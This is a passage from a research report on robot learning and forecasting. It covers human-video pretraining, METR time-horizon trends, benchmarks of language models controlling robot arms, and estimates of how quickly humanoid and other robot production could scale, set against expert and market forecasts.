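More pretraining can also reduce the work needed for each new robot. In tests with new backgrounds, Ma and colleagues' model, pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video, needed only 5 demonstrations per task to beat a model trained on 50 demonstrations and no human video. They also tested models on a real robot with a different tablecloth and lighting, giving them 40 attempts each. The model pretrained on the full 50,000 hours succeeded in 67.5% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for the model without the video.

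But results in the same experiments depended heavily on small amounts of carefully matched data. Zheng and colleagues taught a robot to fold a shirt, with a score of 0.88, from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. This worked only after an extra stage of training on about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, made with matching cameras. In *Motus2*, a similar stage raised average success on five tasks from 51% to 84%. Ma and colleagues gained nine points in tests with new backgrounds by describing every hand movement in the same coordinates, without adding to their 1,000 hours of video.

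The case for scale is stronger in unfamiliar surroundings, where more human video brought large gains in simulation and on a real robot. Engineering has more support in tasks that depend on precise contact. Xu and colleagues' robot improved most when they changed its demonstrations or what it had to cope with, and Yuan and colleagues saw no steady gain in predicting finger movements. Neither approach has yet produced a robot that needs no preparation for its tasks. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success on 20 real tasks without further training rose from 20.0% to 30.5%.

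Domae and colleagues propose plotting a robot's success rate against the amount of work people put into adapting it, measured in demonstrations, trials or interventions. If scale is enough, each larger model should need less of this work to reach the same success rate. Many of the studies they reviewed report results for only one or a few amounts of work, often too few to draw the curve.

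## Measured rates of improvement

Scaling experiments relate a robot's performance to its training data, but forecasting when robots will reach a threshold requires a rate of improvement over time. The few measured rates differ widely. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reported that AI's abilities in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months, while those of Tesla's driver-assistance system doubled about every 20 months. In October 2026, a test of language models on a two-armed robot gave a doubling time of 53.9 days.

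### METR's comparison across domains

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the time horizon in 2025 and first measured it on software and research tasks. To find out whether other skills were improving as fast, it took nine existing benchmarks with published AI scores and estimated how long people need for the tasks in them. It then fitted this formula:

ln(odds of success) = β × log₂(h / t)

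Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the AI's time horizon at a 50% success rate, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's average β for software was about 0.6. With that value, an AI with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to work out both h and β. In those cases, METR assumed that β was 0.6 and solved for h. It based each trend only on models that set a new record.

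AI's time horizons in science questions, mathematics contests and programming ranged from 50 minutes to 200 or more. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks occurred in more than 75% of a sample of failures on one computer-use benchmark, even where the AI had planned its steps well. Robots often fail in a similar way, so it is mildly encouraging for robotics that computer use was improving about as fast as the other skills.

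METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential, but it warned that each result was noisy. Benchmark tasks are usually easy to run and score, so training models for them is simpler than training models for real work. People may also build benchmarks mainly for skills that are about to improve.

### Self-driving cars

METR measured driving differently because a car can fail at any moment of a journey, rather than passing or failing a fixed list of tasks. A disengagement occurs when the driver takes over from the software, and METR counted an hour without one as success at an hour-long task. The data came from Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two apps. METR gave city and highway miles equal weight and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

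If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of k minutes between them, the chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). It falls to 50% when t = k × ln 2, or about 0.69k. A car that averaged ten hours between disengagements would therefore have a 50% horizon of about seven hours. But its 99% horizon would be only six minutes, so the car could seem excellent to its owner and still need a driver.

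Tesla's rate was about 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months, which amounts to an eightfold improvement in five years. Owners may use the software only where they expect it to work, which would make it look more reliable than it is. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla but did not publish the data needed for a comparison. The rate therefore describes one company's system and may not apply to the best self-driving cars.

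Waymo's reports to California on its test cars show that a short trend can be misleading. The average distance between disengagements rose from about 13,000 miles in 2019 to 30,000 in 2020, which implies a doubling time of ten months. In 2021 it fell to about 8,000 miles. Waymo nearly quadrupled its test driving that year, and the average can fall when a company moves its tests to harder streets, even if the software is improving. Companies also have some discretion over which disengagements to report.

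### Language models controlling robot arms

Most of the robot models described so far learned from recordings of robots or of people's hands. Researchers have recently been testing whether general-purpose language models that interpret images can control a robot without such training. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison on real hardware. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

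The researchers tested four models from OpenAI, three from Google and two from Anthropic. They ran some models at several settings, such as longer reasoning or faster service, which made 15 combinations of model and setting. Each combination had 20 trials at each of six tasks: stacking bowls, putting objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring toy fruit, and standing bottles upright.

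At each turn, the model received camera images and the positions of the arms, then chose a position, angle and opening width for each gripper. Ordinary software converted these choices into joint angles and blocked movements that were too large. A trial ended after 40 actions if the model had not already finished or given up.

Scores included partial credit. In the safe task, for example, each of three objects was worth 25% and closing the lid was worth the remaining 25%. The strongest models averaged 45% to 48% over the six tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

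Leet and colleagues fitted an exponential trend to the record scores by release date and found a doubling time of 53.9 days (95% interval: 36.1 to 59.5). When they left out one record at a time, the estimates fell between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

The newer models did better largely because they wasted fewer actions. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasp attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. The bowls' walls were so thin that the gripper's sensor gave almost the same reading whether or not it was holding one. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl, while weaker ones often let go of a bowl they had already grasped and tried again.

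### How far to trust the 53.9 days

The trend covers about three months, or fewer than two doublings. Its 95% interval comes from repeatedly resampling the scores within each task, so it reflects only chance variation between trials. Other tasks, robots or models could give a rate well outside that interval.

The near-tie for first place affected the doubling time. In 45% of the resamples, Gemini 4 Argon set a record and the doubling time was around 53 days. In the others, the last record came on 22 September and the doubling time was around 42 days. Some of the newer models also had more chances to set a record, because the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra at four settings and Opus 5.5 at three, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 at only one each.

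GPT-6 Astra graded every trial from video, including its own, and the paper does not compare its grades with a person's. The doubling time would not change if it inflated every score by the same proportion, but progress would look faster than it was if it graded newer models more leniently.

The score also cannot exceed 100%, so from 48.4% it can double only about once more, which would take eight weeks at the fitted rate. The real limit may be lower, because the models almost always failed the bottle task. In 180 trials, the nine models at their best settings stood one bottle upright six times and never managed two. The arms had to stretch almost fully to reach the bottles. If scores on that task stayed near zero, a model with perfect scores on the other five would average about 83%.

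Leet and colleagues think that raising the limit of 40 actions would almost certainly help every model, since most kept making progress until they ran out of actions or made an error they could not undo. *MotorMind* (2026) casts some doubt on this. In its simulated test of a different control system, average success was 66.7% with time limits of 300 and 450 seconds, 50% with 900 seconds and 60% with an hour.

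### Other tests of the same models

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compared language models with 40 published robot policies, which are trained models that choose a robot's movements. On 42 simulated tasks, the language model GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 22.5%, compared with 19.3% for the best robot policy. The language models had an advantage because the researchers gave them descriptions of the tasks and scoring that the robot policies did not receive.

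Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It succeeded in 60% of attempts to push a T-shaped block into place, a task on which no robot policy exceeded 1%. But it built a tower only 2% of the time, compared with 79% for the best policy, and knocked over the existing blocks in at least one attempt. On tasks that needed precision, it averaged 4%. These results suggest that language models are catching up faster in understanding instructions than in controlling physical contact.

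An older model, GPT-5.5, succeeded only 0.9% of the time in the same simulation. Astra's success rate is more than four and a half doublings higher, which shows how easily a percentage can double when it starts near zero. Leet and colleagues give partial credit, which avoids some of this problem, so their trend is a better guide than one based on complete successes.

Zhang and colleagues then tried Astra on real robots but stopped because it repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt. They kept records of 33 trials, only one of which was a complete success. These trials are a selected sample, so they can't be used to estimate Astra's success rate on real hardware. They do show that a model can rank first in simulation and still be unsafe for controlling a real robot.

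Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, got much better results on real hardware with the same make of arm that Leet and colleagues used. They let the AI write its own programs, measure distances with a depth camera and keep trying for up to two hours. With Astra in control, the robot succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight set-ups, including assembling parts, flipping dice and throwing an object at a target. In the eighth, folding both ends of a towel at once, it succeeded in three of five trials. Each set-up had only 5 or 10 trials.

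Successful trials took 11 to 51 minutes on average, and the AI cost about $7 to $24 per trial. In one 48.6-minute assembly run, planning and reasoning took up 68% of the time, so even a model that reasoned instantly would have needed about 15 minutes. A second version of the system, which grouped several movements between rounds of reasoning, cut the average time for assembling four pairs of parts from 37 minutes to under 8, and the cost from $16.62 to $3.82.

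GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were among the weaker models in Leet and colleagues' test, but each succeeded in all five of its trials on a simpler assembly task run by Jia and colleagues. The tasks differed, but this suggests that better tools and more time can make up for a weaker model. Part of the 54-day trend may therefore reflect how well each model coped with a basic interface and a tight limit on actions.

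The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), Astra chose the gripper's movements in simulated tasks that required memory and succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts. People had scored 90.5%, although they used a different interface. A forecaster could start from 22% or 92% for the same model, depending on the benchmark.

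### Measures that could carry a longer trend

Leet and colleagues also measured how fast and how cheaply the models worked. The best rate rose from 12.4 completed subtasks an hour to 54.4 in 57 days, and the lowest cost fell from $2.36 per subtask to $0.38 in 55 days. The fitted trends imply that speed doubled every 45.4 days and cost halved every 23.2 days. The researchers call these estimates exploratory because they rest on only four records for speed and three for cost.

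Speed and cost have no 100% ceiling, so they could measure progress for longer than the task score can. Speed will eventually reach the limit of how fast the arms can move safely. Cost could keep falling, but it depends partly on what AI companies charge, so a discount would look like technical progress.

The speed and cost records also came from different models. Astra set the speed record at a cost of $4.51 per subtask, or about $245 an hour. Gemini 3.8 Flash set the cost record at roughly $5.50 an hour but completed only about 14 subtasks an hour. An employer needs one machine that is fast, cheap and reliable enough, so a useful trend would track the cost of a finished job at a fixed speed and success rate.

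Researchers could track reliability by the average number of attempts between failures. This number is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%, and it has no upper limit. The drawback is that tests have to get longer as robots become more reliable.

For continuous work such as sorting packages, researchers could adapt the driving measure by recording the time between human interventions. They would also have to report the robot's speed, since a slower robot gets less done in the same time.

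### What a robot time horizon would need

A time horizon would make robots easier to compare with people and with other kinds of AI, and it could keep growing as long as researchers added longer tasks. It would not measure how long a robot can run alone. For example, Jia and colleagues' robot worked for 37 minutes on an assembly job that a person could probably finish in a few minutes.

To measure a time horizon for robots, researchers would need many tasks that take people anything from a few seconds to several hours. METR's suite for software has 228 tasks. When METR (2026) expanded it, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest.

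They would also have to decide whether the people being timed should use their own hands or control the robot remotely. The remote operator of 1X's Neo took two minutes to fold a piece of clothing that most people could fold by hand in a few seconds. Timing people who use their own hands shows how much labour a robot could replace, while timing people who control the same robot shows how much of the remaining gap is due to the AI rather than the hardware.

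The time horizon also means little unless longer tasks are harder for the robot. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task raises the odds of failure by less than about 28%. Many robot tasks might not meet this standard. Stacking bowls and standing up bottles both take a person a few seconds, yet the five stronger models in Leet and colleagues' test stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials and almost never stood up a bottle. The size of the gap around a plug, or the distance to an object, may predict failure better than the time a person needs.

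Even in software, difficulty does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend measured for robots could speed up or slow down for the same reason, without any change in how fast the technology was improving.

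Testing for high reliability would take far more time and labor. A METR note (2026) by one of the time horizon's main authors says that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. If the tasks in a band take a human one hour, a robot working at a quarter of human speed would need 1,200 hours to try each one once, which is about seven weeks of continuous running. Someone would also have to reset the objects each time and keep the hardware the same for every model.

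Nobody appears to have built such a measure for physical robots. In a 2025 study, METR collected data on 18 tasks from RLBench, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, but it used the length of the recorded demonstrations instead of the time people take to do the tasks. It left checking whether the longer tasks were harder to future work.

The METR note also says that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. It does not explain the method behind this figure, which covers only one kind of task. If the figure is roughly right, a horizon of eight hours was about eight doublings away. That would take 14 months if the horizon doubled every 53.9 days, and 13 years if it doubled every 20 months.

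## How fast production could grow after a threshold

If robots could do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than factories now make. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly manufacturers could meet that demand. They assumed a date for reaching this threshold, rather than trying to predict it, and asked what factories and parts suppliers could do afterwards. The timing of their production estimates is therefore only as reliable as the assumed date.

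### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière began with how many robots of each type manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

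The figure for arms is close to the 600,000 industrial robots that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) later counted. Even in this mature market, the IFR's September 2025 forecast of that year's total was about 4% too low.

Humanoid production is growing faster than that of other robots, but its trend is the least reliable, partly because growth is easier at low volumes. Doubling output from 8,000 robots a year to 16,000 takes only 8,000 more, and the Chinese company AgiBot alone shipped more than that in the first half of 2026. Most purchases are for research and marketing, and that demand could run out long before factories and households want millions of humanoids. If the trend continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a projection Denain and Rivière call much more speculative than theirs for other robots. They still give the trend some weight because humanoid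 output is growing faster than that of many products at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to automate their production lines.

The trend continued in the first half of 2026. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped, up 432% on a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). At that rate, shipments double every five months. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000, up nearly 300%, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, up from 5,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Both of the lower counts imply a doubling about every six months.

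The head of a Chinese industry body gave a much higher figure, more than 40,000 from China alone (廖, 2026, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*). Estimates for 2025 also differ. The consultancy Omdia estimated 13,000 (People's Daily Online, 2026, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*), while IFR counted only about 7,000 full-size robots. A twofold error in the count shifts a forecast by only one doubling time, about six months at the current rate. It matters more whether that rate will last, which depends on what buyers do with the robots. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses now make up over 70% of shipments, but "commercial" could include greeting customers in a showroom.

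### Sudden demand in the past

Denain and Rivière looked at wars to estimate how much a demand shock would speed up production. They compared the factor by which annual output grew each year before and after demand jumped. The last column divides the later factor by the earlier one.

| Case | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
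| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They concluded that a shock speeds up growth by 1.4 to 2.2 times in the most comparable cases. This range leaves out rubber, which started from almost nothing and still took four years to become an industry, and drones, the only robots on the list. The drone figure probably understates the effect of the war because it is a world total. Makers of the small attack drones used in Ukraine started in workshops and reached production of more than 2 million a year.

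Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, which means it grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year. A speedup that multiplied this annual factor by 1.4 to 2.2 would raise it to between 3.2 and 5.1, so output would double every five to seven months. Denain and Rivière give doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds, and 10 to 16 months for arms, wheeled robots and drones.

They are unsure whether wars are a good guide to how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any of these products did. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and output fell sharply once the orders stopped.

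### Factories

Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint, compared with the usual 10 to 12. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, though a company could convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

They based the floor space on a factory that Agility Robotics built for its Digit humanoid. It covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. They assumed it could reach 60% of the target, which works out at about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the figure for cars. Making 10 million humanoids a year would then require:

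10,000,000 / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet

That is about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build them and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

The staffing estimate may be too low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at its factory, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 workers across 110 million square feet. Larger plants should need fewer people per robot, but they would have to need less than a sixth as many to match even the top of the range. The factory's output target is also unproven, because it was making only about 150 to 500 robots a year when Denain and Rivière wrote.

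### Gear reducers

Most parts would not limit production. For example, manufacturers make about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and raises the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb.

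A humanoid needs several types. Planetary reducers suit joints that bear heavy loads, such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave gears are compact enough for wrists and fingers. Dividing the world's annual output of each type by the number in one robot gives the most humanoids that suppliers could support:

| Reducer | World output a year | Per humanoid | Most humanoids a year |
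|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Reducer supply therefore limits production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output in 2025. The real limit is lower, because this calculation assumes that all the world's reducers go into humanoids, when factory arms need them too. If humanoid output kept doubling every six months from its 2025 level, it would reach 500,000 a year within two and a half years, so suppliers would have to expand even without a shock.

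Suppliers can probably increase production of reducers quickly. Reducers need tolerances measured in micrometres, but not the clean rooms that chip factories use. Denain and Rivière expect suppliers to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, in line with current plans. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible after a shock, which would be enough for 5 million to 15 million humanoids a year. Nobody appears to have checked these reducer figures independently.

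### A shock at the end of 2027

In Denain and Rivière's scenario, the doubling time for humanoids lengthens to nine months and output reaches 200,000 a year by the end of 2027. The market researchers' counts for early 2026 are consistent with that. Demand then jumps. With a nine-month doubling time, output multiplies by about 2.5 a year, so three years at the wartime accelerations would give:

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million

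200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million

Denain and Rivière round this to 10 million to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Their final estimates, also annual rates at the end of 2030, are lower because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories and reducer supply would take at least a year to start catching up. That leaves about two years of rapid growth.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Difficult |
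|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Drone production can grow fastest because drones need neither specialised factories nor precision reducers. Reuters reports that Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid robot shipments to reach 500,000 by 2030, while Bank of America expects 1.2 million.

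The high ends of the plausible ranges for humanoids and quadrupeds are not plausible together, because both robots use planetary reducers, about six in a humanoid and four in a quadruped. Making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would take 120 million reducers, which is 40 times current output and more than the 30-fold increase that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. The low ends would together take 62 million reducers, or about 21 times current output.

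### Better hands and closed borders

These figures are for a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say such designs could triple the number of reducers per robot. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, each humanoid would need 56 of these gears instead of 12, and current supply would support only about 210,000 robots a year. Suppliers might also need new production lines, because finger reducers are much smaller than the rest.

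Simple hands may be enough for the first large buyers, since warehouses and light manufacturing do not need a full range of finger movements. Better software can also make up for a crude gripper, as Physical Intelligence has shown on some precise tasks. Homes would probably need better hands, so household robots could remain scarce after warehouse robots become common.

Trade restrictions would affect some countries much more than world production. Chinese companies made more than 97% of the humanoids that Smart Analytics Global counted in early 2026, and they could keep expanding while the United States kept out their new models. American buyers would have to wait for factories outside China. An American plant begun at the end of 2027 would open at about the end of 2029, or sooner if its owner converted a car plant.

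The Federal Communications Commission will probably exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to The Standard's *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI buildout*. That would ease the shortage, but China could retaliate by withholding parts. In 2025, it restricted exports of the rare earths that motors need. Chinese reducer makers are also expanding aggressively, so a Western robot factory could lack gears even if it opens on time.

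### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories. If robots could do that work too, manufacturers would no longer run short of workers, and robots could help build more factories. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy could grow this way. He assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, already existed and could control robots.

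Binder used US government tables that show what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. In his model, he replaced the workers with robots and computer chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. Output doubled in about a year, or in well under two years when he allowed for construction delays. If the economy reinvested only half its output, it would grow by about 50% a year and double every 20 months.

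Humanoid production would have to grow faster than that in the 2027 scenario. It would rise from 200,000 a year to between 5 million and 10 million in three years, doubling every six to eight months. A new industry can grow this fast by taking steel, motors and electricity from a much larger existing economy. Robots that build robots would therefore matter most later, when robot makers needed more materials and power than existing industries could spare. These robots could also shorten the early years somewhat by speeding up construction.

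Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy. In the model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years, while electricity generation takes about four years to double. Binder counts factory arms and self-driving excavators as robots, so his total is not directly comparable with Denain and Rivière's range for humanoids.

Some people look to biology for an upper limit on growth, since a population of fruit flies can double in days. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* agrees that this shows physical things can multiply very quickly, but treats it as weak evidence about AI. Unlike fruit flies, which find their food ready-made, robot factories need mines, smelters and chip plants.

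### Converting the car industry

A much higher estimate comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, an essay on the website of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Benjamin Todd asked what would happen if car makers switched to robots, as they switched to aircraft and tanks in the Second World War. He compared the two products by weight, assuming that half of the industry's capacity would be lost in the conversion:

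90 million cars × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks the industry might reach that in under five years. If nobody could use the car factories, he estimates that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. He also guesses that superintelligent AI could make growth 2 to 10 times faster than in the past.

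Weight understates how hard humanoids are to make, because each one packs many motors and gears into 80 kilograms. Denain and Rivière found that a square foot of factory makes about as many humanoids as cars, so all the world's car plants would produce roughly 80 million humanoids a year, about a tenth of the 840 million estimated by weight. Reducers are an even bigger obstacle, since 840 million humanoids would need about 5 billion planetary reducers, 1,700 times current output. Todd acknowledges that some component might become the bottleneck and asks readers who know manufacturing to comment.

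### When the clock starts

Todd's estimate of output differs from Denain and Rivière's by a factor of around 100, partly because Todd allows five years instead of three. But the date of the threshold is more uncertain than the length of the build-up. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that a few years' delay in adopting it hardly matters by comparison. If the shock came at the end of 2032 instead of 2027, Denain and Rivière's three-year build-up would last until the end of 2035, though manufacturers might start with more factories.

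Demand may also rise in steps rather than in a single shock, for example if robots become good enough for parcel sorting one year and kitchen work five years later. Each step would probably be too small to make reducer suppliers expand 30-fold.

Cotra and Lee debated whether the growth that matters has already begun. Cotra thinks software limits humanoids more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make many existing robots useful at once, and on Denain and Rivière's assumptions there would be roughly 200,000 humanoids by the end of 2027. Lee thinks the robots' hands and durability also fall far short. If so, manufacturers would have to redesign the robots and refit their factories before they could start scaling up production.

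## Forecasts by experts, markets and companies

Denain and Rivière had to assume a date for the jump in demand, because nobody has a reliable forecast of when robots will be able to do most manual work. But AI researchers answering surveys, volunteers on forecasting websites, companies that sell robots and others have published many dates for narrower milestones. Enough of those dates have passed to give some idea of which forecasts deserve trust.

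### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest and longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016, and its fourth edition, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. The first edition asked when AI would be able to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee", assemble any LEGO set from the instructions using non-specialized robot hardware, and beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets using a two-legged robot. The combined answers gave laundry folding a 50% chance of being possible within 5.6 years (about early 2022), the LEGO set within 8.4 years (about late 2024) and the race within 11.8 years (about early 2028).

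Nobody can score these dates exactly, because the researchers were predicting when a task would become feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it in less than a year if it chose to. A task could therefore be feasible long before any robot does it. But several well-funded companies had chosen to work on laundry, and in February 2026 their robots still failed about a quarter of the time on harder items such as jeans, so the date for laundry was probably at least three years too early.

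The race may have become feasible earlier than forecast. In April 2026, a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in just over 50 minutes without remote control, several minutes faster than the human world record. At that pace it would run 5 kilometres in about 12 minutes, also faster than the human record. A closed course is easier than ordinary city streets, but the result fits the pattern of robots learning to move around sooner than they learn to handle objects.

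If the researchers' 50% dates were good forecasts, about half the tasks would arrive after those dates, so one late date and one early one do not show that the researchers were biased.

Individual researchers disagree widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which 16 people estimated the chance that AI would be able to fold laundry within ten years. The median estimate was 55%, but answers ranged from 10% to 100%, with the middle half between 27% and 90%. For assembling LEGO, the median of 22 estimates was 58%. With so few answers, another group of researchers could easily have produced a quite different median.

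The 2023 edition collected about 250 estimates for each task. Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Laundry folding again had at least a 50% chance within ten years. Physically installing the electrical wiring in a new home was not forecast to reach a 50% chance for 17 years, until about 2040. It was one of six tasks out of 39 with a wait of more than ten years. An electrician has to drill through timber and pull cable through walls, and each house is different, so the job requires both precise manipulation and the transfer of skills to new settings.

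These dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked half the researchers when a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it would be by a given year. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, answers to the first question implied a 50% chance after 17 years, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance after 34.

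Asking about jobs instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that people may think of physical work when considering occupations and not when considering tasks. If so, the gap partly reflects how far behind researchers expect robots to be. But the researchers who answered about occupations had first been asked about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through examples may have made them more cautious.

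The 2026 edition puts the date at 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the robot results described earlier. Only 10% of those invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because the survey recruits from conferences where those companies now publish less.

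Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for machines to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. A five-year shift in the general date therefore does not mean that the dates for laundry or wiring shifted by the same amount.

The 2023 survey also has a little evidence on demand. Researchers estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs, including funding. They thought all the inputs had mattered, and that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have done the most harm. However, so many answered "no difference" or "all progress lost" that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question. The question also covered AI as a whole, not just robotics, and money buys computing power more readily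 than robot data.

### Forecasting platforms

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and build up a record of accuracy, has a question on whether a "commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" will be priced under $20,000 before 2030. In July 2026, 112 forecasters put the chance at 74%. If the monthly chance were constant, that would imply even odds by about the spring of 2028.

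The 74% forecast is better evidence about prices than about reliability. 1X's Neo costs $20,000, so a discount of one dollar would meet the price condition, and UBTECH's U1 starts at about $17,000. Learning from video is harder, but the question sets no success rate or number of tasks. A robot that learned to wave after watching a few clips might qualify, though it would be far less useful than one that learned ten household chores. Metaculus lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria as a reason to expect a yes. The main reason it gives to expect a no is that complex tasks still require teleoperation.

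Epoch AI has also launched robotics questions with Metaculus. If they are worded as precisely as Rivière and Denain's tests, they should be easy to resolve.

Of two older Metaculus questions on general AI, only the second requires a system that can control a robot. In recent years, forecasters have dated the first, "weakly general" system to the late 2020s and the second, more demanding one to the early 2030s. The gap between these dates could seem to show how long forecasters expect robotics to lag behind other kinds of AI.

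| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a text-based Turing test | Pass a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | Resolve ambiguous pronouns, score well in school mathematics | Average at least 90% on a broad exam, with no subject below 75% |
| Other software skill | Explore all of the video game Montezuma's Revenge | Solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
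| Physical task | None | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions |

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. In the adversarial version, the judge looks for ways to expose the machine.

The second system has to pass every test, so its date depends on the last test passed. If a robot could assemble the model car in 2029 but no AI passed the two-hour conversation test until 2032, removing the car from the question would not change the date. The gap between the two questions' dates could also be shorter than the robotics delay if the video game delayed the first system. Forecasters would have to date the same question with and without the model car to measure the robotics delay properly.

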